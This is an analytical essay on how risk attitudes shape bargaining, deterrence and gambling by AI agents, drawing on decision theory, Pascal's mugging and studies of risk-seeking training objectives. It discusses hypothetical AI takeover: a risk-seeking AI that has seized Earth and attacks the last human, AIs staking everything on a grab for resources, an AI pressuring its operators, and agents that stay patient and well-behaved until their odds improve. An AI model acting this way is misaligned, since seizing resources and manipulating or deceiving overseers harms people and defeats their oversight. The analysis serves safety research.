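# Bargaining and deterrence among AI agents with different risk attitudes

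## Utility, risk attitudes and the terms of a bargain

Bargaining theory studies how agents divide something each of them wants, and what happens when they fail to agree. Much depends on the agents' attitudes to risk, because turning down an offer is usually a gamble that could leave an agent with more or with nothing. Economists built the theory with people, firms and states in mind. AI systems that pursued their own goals and competed for money or computing power would face the same choices, but their attitudes to risk might not resemble human ones.

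Agents with different risk attitudes can choose differently between $40 for sure and a fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses this example and argues for training AI systems to take the $40. The coin flip pays $50 on average, so an agent that considers only the average payout will flip. Other agents' choices depend on their utility function over resources, which assigns a number to each quantity of resources so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average number.

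Suppose an agent can take $40 for sure or flip a coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. If its utility is the square root of the money, $100 has utility 10 and $0 has utility 0, so the flip averages 5. A sure $25 also has utility 5, so the agent considers it exactly as good as the flip. Economists call this sum the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Since $40 is more than $25, the agent takes the $40. If utility equals the money, the certainty equivalent is $50 and the agent flips. If utility is the square of the money, heads has utility 10,000, the flip averages 5,000, and the certainty equivalent is the square root of 5,000, or about $71, so the agent would flip even if offered $70 for sure.

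A fourth agent, which will matter later, has utility 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. The coin flip gives it an average utility of about 0.316, the same as receiving roughly $38 for certain, so it also takes the $40, though it only slightly prefers it.

### Expected utility and what it licenses

A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent ranks gambles by this average. An older rule, which Blaise Pascal worked out in letters to Pierre Fermat, was to average the money itself. Buchak's *Decision Theory* explains the problem with that rule using the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet hardly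 anyone would pay much for a ticket. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people average the logarithm of their wealth instead. On that rule the lottery is worth only $2 to someone with no other money.

But why the logarithm, and why should every agent use the same function? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern removed the need to choose one in 1944. They proved that a suitable utility function exists for any agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

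- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if it ranks three gambles from worst to best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good to it as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two others does not change their order.

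Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the theorem's utilities only describe an agent's preferences, without any claim that they correspond to anything the agent recognises. Their scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by seven and adding three changes none of the agent's choices. We therefore cannot tell from two agents' utility functions which of them wants something more.

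The relative sizes of the steps between outcomes do have meaning for a single agent. Stefánsson measures them by offering the agent a choice between the middle outcome and a lottery over the best and the worst, and varying the odds until the agent is indifferent. The opening example was such a measurement. The first agent is indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so $25 lies halfway between nothing and $100 on its scale. The halfway point on the third agent's scale is $71.

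For a risk-averse agent, going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001. Forethought points out that this means only that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. It does not imply that the agent will work less hard for a dollar once it is rich. Philosophers disagree about whether preferences define utility or reveal something real behind it, such as strength of desire, and Buchak lays out the positions. Bargaining models can leave the dispute open because they use only what the agents would choose.

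The theory takes the odds as given, whereas agents in a real conflict must estimate them. Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to agents that supply their own probabilities, so two agents can both satisfy the theory and still disagree about who would win. The theory also sets conditions that no actual agent meets exactly. Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality even requires definite preferences between gambles one will never face. As Forethought notes, maximising expected utility is in general computationally intractable, so AI systems could at best approximate it.

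### Curvature and the running model

The shape of an agent's utility function represents its attitude to risk. If each further unit of resources adds less utility than the last, the graph bends downwards (it is concave) and the agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If each unit adds the same utility, the graph is a straight line and the agent is risk-neutral. If each unit adds more utility than the last, the graph bends upwards (it is convex) and the agent is risk-seeking, meaning it prefers the gamble to the sure amount.

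The standard measure of the bend is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion,

A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function at wealth w and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope cancels the arbitrary scale. The coefficient is positive for risk-averse agents, zero for risk-neutral ones and negative for risk-seeking ones, and for small bets it has a direct reading. To escape a coin flip that wins or loses h dollars, an agent will give up about A × h²/2. With a coefficient of 0.01 and $10 at stake, that is 50 cents.

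Most of the examples from here on use the utility function u(r) = r^k, where r is an agent's share of the total resources, from 0 to 1. The exponent k fully determines the agent's risk attitude. The agent is risk-averse if k is below 1, risk-neutral if k is 1, and risk-seeking if k is above 1. The first three agents have k = 1/2, k = 1 and k = 2. Using shares instead of dollars doesn't change their choices, because it only multiplies each agent's utilities by a constant. A gamble that gives an agent everything with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has expected utility p. Its certainty equivalent is therefore the share s for which s^k = p, which is s = p^(1/k). For an even chance of everything, this gives 25%, 50% and 71% for the three agents, as before.

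The Arrow–Pratt coefficient in this family is (1 − k)/r, which shrinks towards zero as the agent gets richer. The fourth agent's utility function has the form u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), which gives a coefficient of α at every level of wealth. This property is called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The difference appears once the agents have savings.

| Utility function | Arrow–Pratt coefficient | Value of the coin flip to an agent with nothing | Value of the coin flip to an agent with $1,000 |
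|---|---|---|---|
| √w | 1/(2w) | $25.00 | $49.40 |
| w | 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| w² | −1/w | $70.71 | $51.19 |
| 1 − exp(−0.01w) | 0.01 | $37.99 | $37.99 |

If it already has $1,000, the square-root agent turns down the $40 and flips the coin. The CARA agent still takes the $40, and would do so even if it had $1 million. So an observer who knows what an agent chose but not what it already owned can easily misjudge its exponent.

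CARA utility is also bounded above, approaching 1 under this formula, so an even chance of a prize, however large, is worth no more than about $69 to an agent with α = 0.01 that starts from nothing. By contrast, an agent with k = 1/2 values an even chance of the whole stock at a quarter of the stock, whatever its size. Both agents are risk-averse, but conclusions about enormous prizes do not carry over from one to the other.

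A utility function that curves this sharply is hard to believe as an account of people. Stefánsson reviews a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100. If that person maximises expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. The CARA agent is an example, since it refuses every coin flip on which it could lose $70. Rabin's result counts against concave utility as the explanation of people's caution over small sums. We can still analyse an agent that really has such preferences, but whether it would be wise to build one is a separate question.

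Giving each agent a single exponent is also a simplification. Some people buy both lottery tickets and house insurance, and to explain this, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948 that people's utility is convex over some sums of money and concave over others. An AI system could have such a utility function too.

### What the money is for

None of this requires an agent to care about resources for their own sake. Yass's *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024), an informal introduction to the distinction, treats the utility of a quantity of resources as how good an outcome the agent could get with it. On this view, an agent's attitude to money depends on both its goals and what money can buy.

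An agent that wants only paperclips, and values each one as much as the last, can have different attitudes to financial risk depending on what money buys. If each dollar buys one paperclip, the agent's utility is linear in money, and a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth $50 to it. If wire becomes scarcer as the agent buys more, so that the number of paperclips grows only with the square root of spending, the same coin flip is worth $25. If paperclips require a machine that costs $100, and smaller sums buy nothing useful, the agent will refuse even a certain $99 in favor of the coin flip.

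Forethought makes the inference in the other direction. If an agent is risk-neutral in paperclips, money converts into paperclips at a constant rate, the agent knows this, and it picks the action it believes best serves its goals, then it must be risk-neutral in money. Someone who sees the agent take the $40 can conclude that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which one.

### Diminishing returns and dislike of risk

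An agent might also take the $40 because it dislikes gambling as such, even if it values every dollar equally. Expected utility theory has no separate place for this attitude. It is neutral about risk in utility, so it treats a gamble with an average utility of 5 as exactly as good as a sure outcome with utility 5. Buchak thinks this is too strict. On her view, a rational agent may also care about global features of a gamble, such as its worst outcome or its spread, and expected utility is one permissible norm among several.

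Buchak adds a risk function, g, which transforms probabilities. A gamble with two outcomes is worth the utility of the worse one plus g(p) times the difference in utility between them, where p is the probability of the better one. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a discussion of her book, shows that expected utility is the special case in which g(p) = p. If instead g(p) = p² and utility is linear in money, the coin flip for $100 is worth 0 + 1/4 × $100 = $25, the same as for the square-root agent.

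These two agents agree on the value of any gamble that pays one prize or nothing, so the match doesn't depend on the particular numbers. They disagree only when the gamble guarantees some minimum payoff. A coin flip between $100 and $200 is worth $125 to the agent that dislikes risk as such and about $146 to the agent with square-root utility. It may therefore be impossible to tell which kind an agent is from its choices about a winner-takes-all fight.

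The best-known evidence for Buchak's side is a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais. Many people prefer £2,400 for sure to a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 66% chance of nothing, so this combination of preferences violates independence. No utility function over money can produce it, but a risk-averse risk function can. Savage made these choices himself, then decided they were a mistake and changed his mind. According to Stefánsson, the view that such preferences are rational is popular among philosophers, while most economists still regard expected utility as the right norm and use other theories only to describe behaviour.

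From here on, "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" refer to the curvature of utility over resources. Classical bargaining theory uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so results about curvature can draw on it directly. Agents that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are also immune to the usual money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it poorer for certain. Forethought makes this argument in preferring constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to rank-dependent theories like Buchak's.

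### Two agents and one stock

Suppose agents A and B claim the same resources. They can agree that A gets a share x and B gets the rest, or they can fight, in which case A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. The disagreement point is what each agent gets if they don't agree, which here is the gamble of a fight. If A's utility from a share x is x^k, A values that gamble as much as a certain share of p^(1/k). The bargaining range is the set of fixed splits that both agents prefer to fighting. If p = 1/2 and both agents have k = 1/2, the range contains every split that gives each agent more than a quarter of the resources.

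Even if the agents find a split inside the range, the agreement may fail if one side can go back on it. A commitment is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a promise or threat even if it would later prefer not to. For example, A might gain control of the whole stock but still have to hand B its share. Verification is any means of checking another agent's capabilities, preferences or compliance, such as B inspecting the forces that A says give it good odds. Deterrence prevents an action by making its expected consequences worse for the agent than those of restraint. B might, for instance, arrange for the stock to be destroyed if A attacks.

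Yass tells a story in which all of these appear. The last human on Earth lives in a townhouse surrounded by a convex AI that has taken everything else, and keeps a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe as a deterrent. Burglar alarms check that the AI keeps its distance, and they are wired to the bomb, so carrying out the threat requires no further decision from the human. The AI's best plan for seizing the house has only a tiny chance of working, and whether the AI stays away depends on how much it values that chance.

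## Why a small chance of a large gain can outweigh a secure share

Suppose an agent holds a secure share s of all resources. It can keep this share, or stake it on a gamble that gives it everything with probability p and otherwise leaves it with nothing. In the running model, keeping the share has utility s^k and the gamble has expected utility p, so the agent gambles when

p > s^k.

The table shows the lowest odds of winning at which agents with different exponents will stake what they have.

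| Exponent k | Agent holds 90% | Agent holds 50% | Agent holds one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 71% | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10 | 35% | about 0.1% | 1 in 10^90 |
| 100 | about 0.003% | about 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^900 |

How far an agent's exponent k lies above 1 matters a great deal. An agent that holds 90% of everything and has k = 2 will fight for the rest with an 81% chance of winning, while a risk-neutral agent would want 90%. That difference is fairly small, and neither agent would start a fight it expected to lose. At k = 10, the agent will fight even if it expects to lose almost two times in three, and at k = 100, a one in 38,000 chance of winning is enough.

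These figures assume that the loser gets nothing. If a defeated agent would still keep a share f, the threshold falls to (s^k − f^k)/(1 − f^k). For a risk-neutral agent that holds half the resources and would keep a quarter after a defeat, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. With the same shares, it falls from 71% to 41% for k = 1/2, and from 25% to 20% for k = 2.

### Small shares and vast prizes

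An agent doesn't have to be risk-seeking to accept terrible odds. If the prize is m times what the agent already has, the lowest chance of winning it will accept is 1/m^k, so a large enough m can lower that threshold as much as a large exponent k can. An AI system that controls a billionth of the resources it might seize will gamble at odds of one in a billion if it is risk-neutral. With square-root utility, it will still gamble at about 3 in 100,000, nearly the same odds that the k = 100 agent accepts when it holds 90%. Someone who saw only the odds at which these two agents attacked could easily mistake one for the other.

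Mildly concave utility like this raises the prize an agent needs before it will gamble, but no nonzero chance of winning is too small if the prize is large enough. An agent with square-root utility and $40 will stake the money on a one-in-a-thousand chance if the prize exceeds $40 million, and on a one-in-a-million chance if the prize exceeds $40 trillion.

Bounded utility sets a floor on the odds an agent will accept. The CARA agent from the previous section, with utility 1 − exp(−0.01w), gets utility 0.33 from $40 and can never get more than 1 from any prize. It therefore refuses to stake the $40 on any chance below 33%, however much it could win. The floor depends on how much the agent values what it already has. If it has only $1, the floor is about 1%, and if it has nothing, it will take any free gamble. A poor agent with bounded utility may therefore still be willing to fight at bad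 odds.

### The exponential agent and the last townhouse

The 2024 townhouse story in *All About Concave and Convex Agents* is about an AI whose utility doubles with every bit of memory it adds, which is far more extreme than any utility function in the table. The post suggests that an AI that had learned to tamper with its own reward, the score it receives for good performance, might have preferences like this, since each extra bit doubles the largest score it can store.

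When the story begins, the AI has nine hundred thousand billion terabytes of memory and is hollowing out a dead Earth for materials. The last human's townhouse takes up one two-thousandth of a billionth of the world, enough for another 300 terabytes. The human's bomb works by vacuum decay, a breakdown of the laws of chemistry that would spread at the speed of light. The AI calculates that its best plan for taking the house has a one in eighty billion chance of working, and that it will lose everything if the plan fails. It fires a volley of tungsten rods at the house's sensors anyway, but the radar detects them and the bomb goes off.

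The AI attacks because of its utility function. If n more bits would multiply its utility by 2^n, and failure would reduce its utility to almost nothing, then attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 1/2^n. When that chance is one in eighty billion, 37 more bits are enough. The AI would therefore have attacked for five bytes of memory, and the house offers 300 terabytes. It also has reason to attack soon, because the alarms keep improving themselves and lowering its odds.

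The bomb fails as a deterrent because it can only destroy what the AI already has, which is worth almost nothing to the AI compared with what it would have if it won. The human could have tried to lower the attack's odds of success further, but no real alarm could lower them enough to make a prize this large not worth attacking for. One commenter on the post noted that the human could instead have offered the AI a lottery with slightly better odds than the attack.

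The story illustrates why a threat of total destruction can fail, but it doesn't show that every risk-seeking agent is impossible to deter. The exponential agent is a mirror image of the CARA agent. Its Arrow–Pratt coefficient is negative and stays the same at every level of wealth, so owning a planet makes it no more careful. An agent with utility r^k, by contrast, becomes less risk-seeking as it gets richer. If it already held all but one two-trillionth of the world, it would need an exponent of about 50 trillion to launch the same attack. With k = 100, it would leave the house alone unless its plan were almost certain to work.

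### Ruin, finite resources and repeated bets

Several commenters on the post doubted that such agents would ever become powerful. Suppose an agent with k = 2 can keep flipping a coin that either doubles its resources or wipes them out. Winning quadruples its utility and happens half the time, so each flip doubles its expected utility and the agent never has a reason to stop. Its chance of surviving ten flips is about one in a thousand, and greater intelligence might only make it lose everything sooner.

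This is true of the agent's long-run prospects, but the first gamble is the dangerous one for everyone else. If an AI system launches an attack that has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, people may die whether or not it succeeds. It doesn't help them that the AI would probably have lost some later gamble. The AI in the townhouse story does ruin itself, but it also destroys the universe.

Another problem with this objection is that the resources one risk-seeking agent loses may go to another. If 1,024 risk-seeking agents with equal resources play a knockout tournament of coin flips, staking everything they have in each round, each has a one in 1,024 chance of winning all ten rounds, but one of them is certain to win and will own everything the others had. Self-ruin makes powerful risk-seeking agents rare only if the losers' resources are destroyed or go to more cautious agents.

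A reply in the same discussion concedes that the story skips the AI's early period, when it would have had to take many risks to get into space and would probably have failed. It suggests that such an AI might be reckless from the start, because the expansion of the universe puts more stars out of reach every day. For instance, the AI might send its operators feverish messages to try to win them over, even if 99 times in 100 this only alarmed them. If so, people may see the first gamble while the AI is still weak, when a failed attempt would do them little harm and would warn them about the AI.

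Risk-seeking agents can also be patient. Suppose an agent with k = 2 holds half of all resources and has a 30% chance of winning everything if it attacks now. That is above its threshold of 25%, but it will wait if it expects its odds to rise to 60% next year and is sure to keep its share until then. Another commenter thought that both linear and convex agents might put most of their effort into research, hoping for a breakthrough in physics that opened up far more resources. A long period of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent is risk-averse.

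The same commenter pointed out that an agent may believe resources are finite, and that an agent which already owns everything has nobody left to gamble with. Finite resources do rule out endless doubling, but they do not change the table, because every threshold in it already assumes a fixed total. They also do the least to discourage gambling when the agent's share is small. A risk-neutral agent with 90% of a finite world needs a 90% chance of winning everything to justify risking its share, while one with a billionth needs only a one-in-a-billion chance.

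A further objection comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting that tells a gambler to stake the fraction of their wealth that gives the highest average logarithm of wealth after each bet. If each bet is at even money with a 60% chance of winning, the gambler stakes 20% of their current wealth each time. One commenter argued that any rational agent facing repeated bets would therefore end up acting cautiously, whatever its utility function. Others replied that the rule suits only agents that are already risk-averse, and the discussion ended without agreement.

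For any fixed number of bets, staking everything every time gives a higher average than Kelly staking. Kelly staking turns the $100 into $148 on average, while staking everything turns it into $619, because a 0.6% chance of $102,400 makes up for losing everything the rest of the time. A risk-neutral agent therefore prefers to stake everything, and a risk-seeking one prefers it even more strongly. Only an agent with logarithmic utility stakes exactly the Kelly amount, 20%. An agent with square-root utility stakes about 38% each time, almost twice as much, however many bets remain.

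The commenter who defended Kelly was right that, over enough bets, a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. We might therefore expect cautious agents to hold most of the wealth after a long history of independent bets against an outside party. But this is a prediction about which agents survive, and it gives a risk-neutral agent no reason to change its preferences. It is also of little use for a single attempt to seize everything, after which there may be no more bets.

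### Prizes without a limit

So far, the most an agent could win has been everything that exists. But an agent might not know how much exists, or might care about something with no obvious maximum, such as the number of happy lives. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether utility should have an upper bound in such cases.

The oldest example is the St. Petersburg lottery, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Like the logarithm, square-root utility gives the original lottery a finite value, which is about $2.91 for an agent that starts with nothing. But if we square the prizes, so that the lottery pays $1, $4, $16 and so on, their utilities are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the average utility is infinite again. We can do the same to any unbounded utility function by making the prizes grow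 fast enough. Robert Aumann's argument for bounded utility, which *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises, needs only one prize. If utility had no upper limit, then for any probability of winning, however small, there would be some prize for which the agent would give up a long and happy life and accept almost certain death.

Someone could exploit an agent like this with only a promise. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal values every additional happy day equally, has unbounded utility, and considers the wallet worth one such day. He puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands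 over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging*, where he wrote that he had no satisfactory resolution.

If each extra happy day adds less to Pascal's utility than the one before, the mugger only has to promise more days. If Pascal's utility were the square root of the number of happy days, he would refuse 10^18 days at these odds but accept any number above 10^32.

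*Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) considers a different reply, that the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise. Bostrom's Pascal makes this point early in the conversation, when the mugger is still offering money. If a tenfold larger promise is always at least ten times less credible, a risk-neutral agent gains nothing from the increase. If it is only five times less credible, a large enough promise will still persuade the agent to hand over the wallet. The defence therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about liars, and an agent with a more convex utility function needs its confidence to fall faster.

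The same trick works with threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate the paperclips there unless the AI hands over a few resources. The AI gives in even if it thinks the threat has only a one in a trillion chance of being genuine. The paper suggests that an AI might change its own utility function to protect itself from such threats.

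The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, so the argument doesn't depend on magic.

A rule that reliably refuses all these offers has drawbacks of its own, even though refusing may seem obviously rational. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

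Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles with small chances of large gains has at least one of three awkward features. It may be reckless, meaning that for any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, a large enough prize at that probability is better than the sure gain. It may be timid, meaning that it sometimes permits an agent to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in the odds. Or it may violate transitivity, so that each gamble in a sequence is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one.

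In the running model, ordinary risk aversion does little to prevent these swaps. An agent with utility t^k, where t is the number of years, will make all 50,000 swaps if k is above about 0.00044. An agent with utility 1 − exp(−0.01t) stops after three swaps, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. It then refuses to accept a 0.1% drop in its odds for any number of further years, which is what Beckstead and Thomas find unreasonable about timidity.

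They also object that timidity makes the value of what we do here depend on distant events that we cannot affect. If value has an upper bound and enough good things have happened in remote galaxies, then even lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost no value. This is a serious problem for a theory of moral value, but much less of one for an agent that wants resources for itself, since it isn't strange for such an agent's choices to depend on what it already owns.

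Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, as a view about moral value. He thinks that spending $2,000 on research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future can be better than spending it on bednets that will certainly save one life. He also thinks contrary intuitions deserve little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

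Wilkinson also considers Bradley Monton's objection that we live only once and make too few choices for long shots to average out. He grants that this may matter when we choose for our own benefit, but replies that so many people make moral choices that some long shots will eventually succeed. That reply does not easily apply to an agent staking everything it has, because losing one such gamble prevents it from taking the next, so its own gains and losses never average out.

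Another approach is to leave utility unbounded and have the agent ignore very small probabilities. According to Beckstead and Thomas, the simplest version fails when every outcome is improbable, such as when a length of life is drawn at random from a continuous range. They repair it by having the agent ignore the extreme ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties, but they consider the result an especially implausible form of timidity. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint, Razdan recommends that AI agents ignore any possibility less likely than a serious fault in their own reasoning. The probability of such a fault might be one in 10 billion for a well-designed system. With that cutoff, the AI in the townhouse story would have stayed away, because its plan had a one in 80 billion chance of success. But the cutoff would not stop an agent with k = 10 and half the world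 from attacking at odds of one in a thousand.

The debate remains open. Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, two AI systems could reason equally well and still disagree about whether to risk a secure share for a one-in-a-billion chance of a much larger gain, so we could not predict their choices from their intelligence alone.

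## Where risk attitudes in AI systems come from and what tests have found

How an AI system treats a gamble depends on what it wants, what situation it is in and how its developers trained it, not on its intelligence alone. An agent will often be risk-averse because it has several uses for resources and funds the best ones first. Suppose it has three projects that each take a third of all resources and are worth 6, 3 and 1 to it. A secure third of the resources is then worth 6, and all of them are worth 10. An even chance of everything or nothing is worth only 5, so the agent prefers the secure third.

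All-or-nothing goals have the opposite effect, as with the paperclip machine that costs $100. An agent whose only project needs 60% of all resources will risk a secure 50% on any gamble that might get it to 60%, however bad the odds. Once it has 60%, it will refuse any gamble that could take it below that level. Because its attitude to risk changes at 60%, no single exponent k describes it.

Competition can make agents with identical goals behave differently. Suppose two AI systems are competing for a market that only one can keep, and that a system with a share r of their combined resources wins with probability r²/(r² + (1 − r)²). This formula only illustrates a contest that favours the larger side. A system with a quarter of the resources has a 10% chance of winning. If it stakes that quarter on a fair coin flip to double it, its chance rises to 25%. The stronger system will refuse the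 same coin flip because it would cut its chance from 90% to 75%.

### Training on the best of several attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. Training usually aims for the highest average reward, which is a risk-neutral goal. But developers often let a model make several attempts and use only the best one, and some recent methods train for this directly. These methods maximize pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, or max@k, the average reward of the best of k attempts.

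Suppose one model always scores 6, while another scores 10 or 0 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5. If each model makes two attempts and only its better score counts, the first still scores 6, but the second averages 7.5, because it scores 0 both times only a quarter of the time. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, use a pair of models with these averages to show that ordinary training and best-of-k evaluation can favour different models.

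If answers are either right or wrong, there is no such trade-off within a single problem, and training for pass@k mainly changes how much weight each problem gets. With k = 10, the method gives a correct answer a weight of about 9 if the model solves that problem 1% of the time, but only 0.02 if it solves it half the time.

With graded rewards, the convexity comes from how much one attempt raises the best score. If the best of the other attempts scored W, an attempt that scores r adds r − W if r is higher and nothing otherwise. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) rewrites the training rule in terms of the average of this gain. The gain is flat until r reaches W and then rises, so it is convex in r. If W is 5, a certain score of 6 adds 1, while an even chance of 10 or 0 adds 2.5 on average.

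In an example from *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward is large for an answer just below 1 and zero for any answer above 1. As the number of attempts, k, grows, the best policy lets more answers exceed 1, because only one needs to land just below it. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the k attempts as a single decision problem in which the agent can take earlier attempts into account. An agent that has already scored 8 should then prefer even a small chance of 10 to a sure 7, because the 7 would add nothing.

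Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, build a risk attitude into training explicitly. Instead of the average reward, their method maximises

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)],

where r is the reward and E is the average over the model's answers. This is the certainty equivalent for an agent with exponential utility. It is close to the average reward when β is near zero, and approaches the best possible reward as β grows. With β = 4, an even chance of full marks or no marks is worth about 83% of full marks. A negative β gives the CARA agent's preferences, and a positive one gives those of the AI in the townhouse story.

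They first tested the method on a choice among 100 options, starting the policy on an option worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. With ordinary training the policy stayed on that option, but with β of at least 4 it found the best one. They then trained five language models on mathematics problems. On six benchmarks, the models became more likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, and their single-attempt accuracy held steady or improved.

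A convex training objective does not necessarily produce an agent with convex preferences over resources. In the experiment with 100 options, each option had a fixed reward, so the successful policies learned to choose a sure 1 over a sure 0.6, as a risk-averse agent also would. The risk-seeking formula made the policy explore. The other experiments rewarded models with marks for mathematics answers, so they are weak evidence of whether the models would gamble with money or computing power. There would be more reason to worry if developers trained a hundred trading agents and kept only the most profitable one. Experiments that train attitudes to resources directly have aimed at risk aversion, as in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026).

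### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent may also gamble because it has little left to lose. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose budget grows with each gain and shrinks with each loss. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, so it gains nothing more but also bears no losses beyond what it had. Its only objective is to maximize total reward, which would ordinarily make it risk-neutral.

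The value of an action to an agent with budget b is

E[max(−b, R)] + E[V(b′)],

where R is the reward, b′ is the budget afterwards, and V(b′) is the most the agent can expect to earn from then on, which is zero if b′ is zero. The first term ignores any loss larger than b, so it favours gambling. The second term favours caution, because an agent that runs out loses all its future rewards.

One example is an AI assistant helping someone with limited patience. The assistant gains 10 if its answer satisfies the person and loses 20 or 100 if it annoys them. The person's patience is currently at 10, and they end the conversation when it runs out.

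| Assistant's choice | Possible rewards | Average | Average if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

If only one round remains, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, even though the moderate one is better on average for the person, who bears the full loss. If many rounds remain, the assistant has more to lose from ending the conversation, so it asks for more detail until the person is patient enough for it to risk a moderate answer. The assistant stops giving the very detailed answer only when its planning horizon passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

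Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with large budgets choose the action with the highest average reward. Agents with small budgets tend to be cautious if they have a long future and to gamble if they have a short one. The researchers point out that the agent's utility function is linear throughout, so this gambling is not risk-seeking in the usual sense. Someone who saw only the last round might think such an agent had convex utility, but it would become risk-neutral if it had more resources.

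Larger penalties would not change the assistant's choice either. It can lose only 10, so a penalty of 1,000 for the worst outcome has the same effect as a penalty of 100. Its designers could instead raise the reward for asking for more detail above 9. This works because asking for more detail never leads to the worst outcome. If every available action might lead to that outcome, no change to the rewards could rule it out.

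### Nine models and a coin flip

The survival model assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows all the odds, so we cannot use it to infer how current AI systems behave. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They offered each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount was between 5 and 15 tokens. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game. They repeated each question 50 times and fitted a curve to the model's choices to estimate its certainty equivalent.

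A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10 tokens, but Mikaelson and colleagues count a score of about 9.5 as risk-neutral. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure amount when offered 10 scores about 9.5. Many models do seem to take the sure amount when the two options are equal on average. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that most models took the gamble on only 11% to 38% of such trials. Otherwise their choices mostly followed the averages. Five models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was better on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worse.

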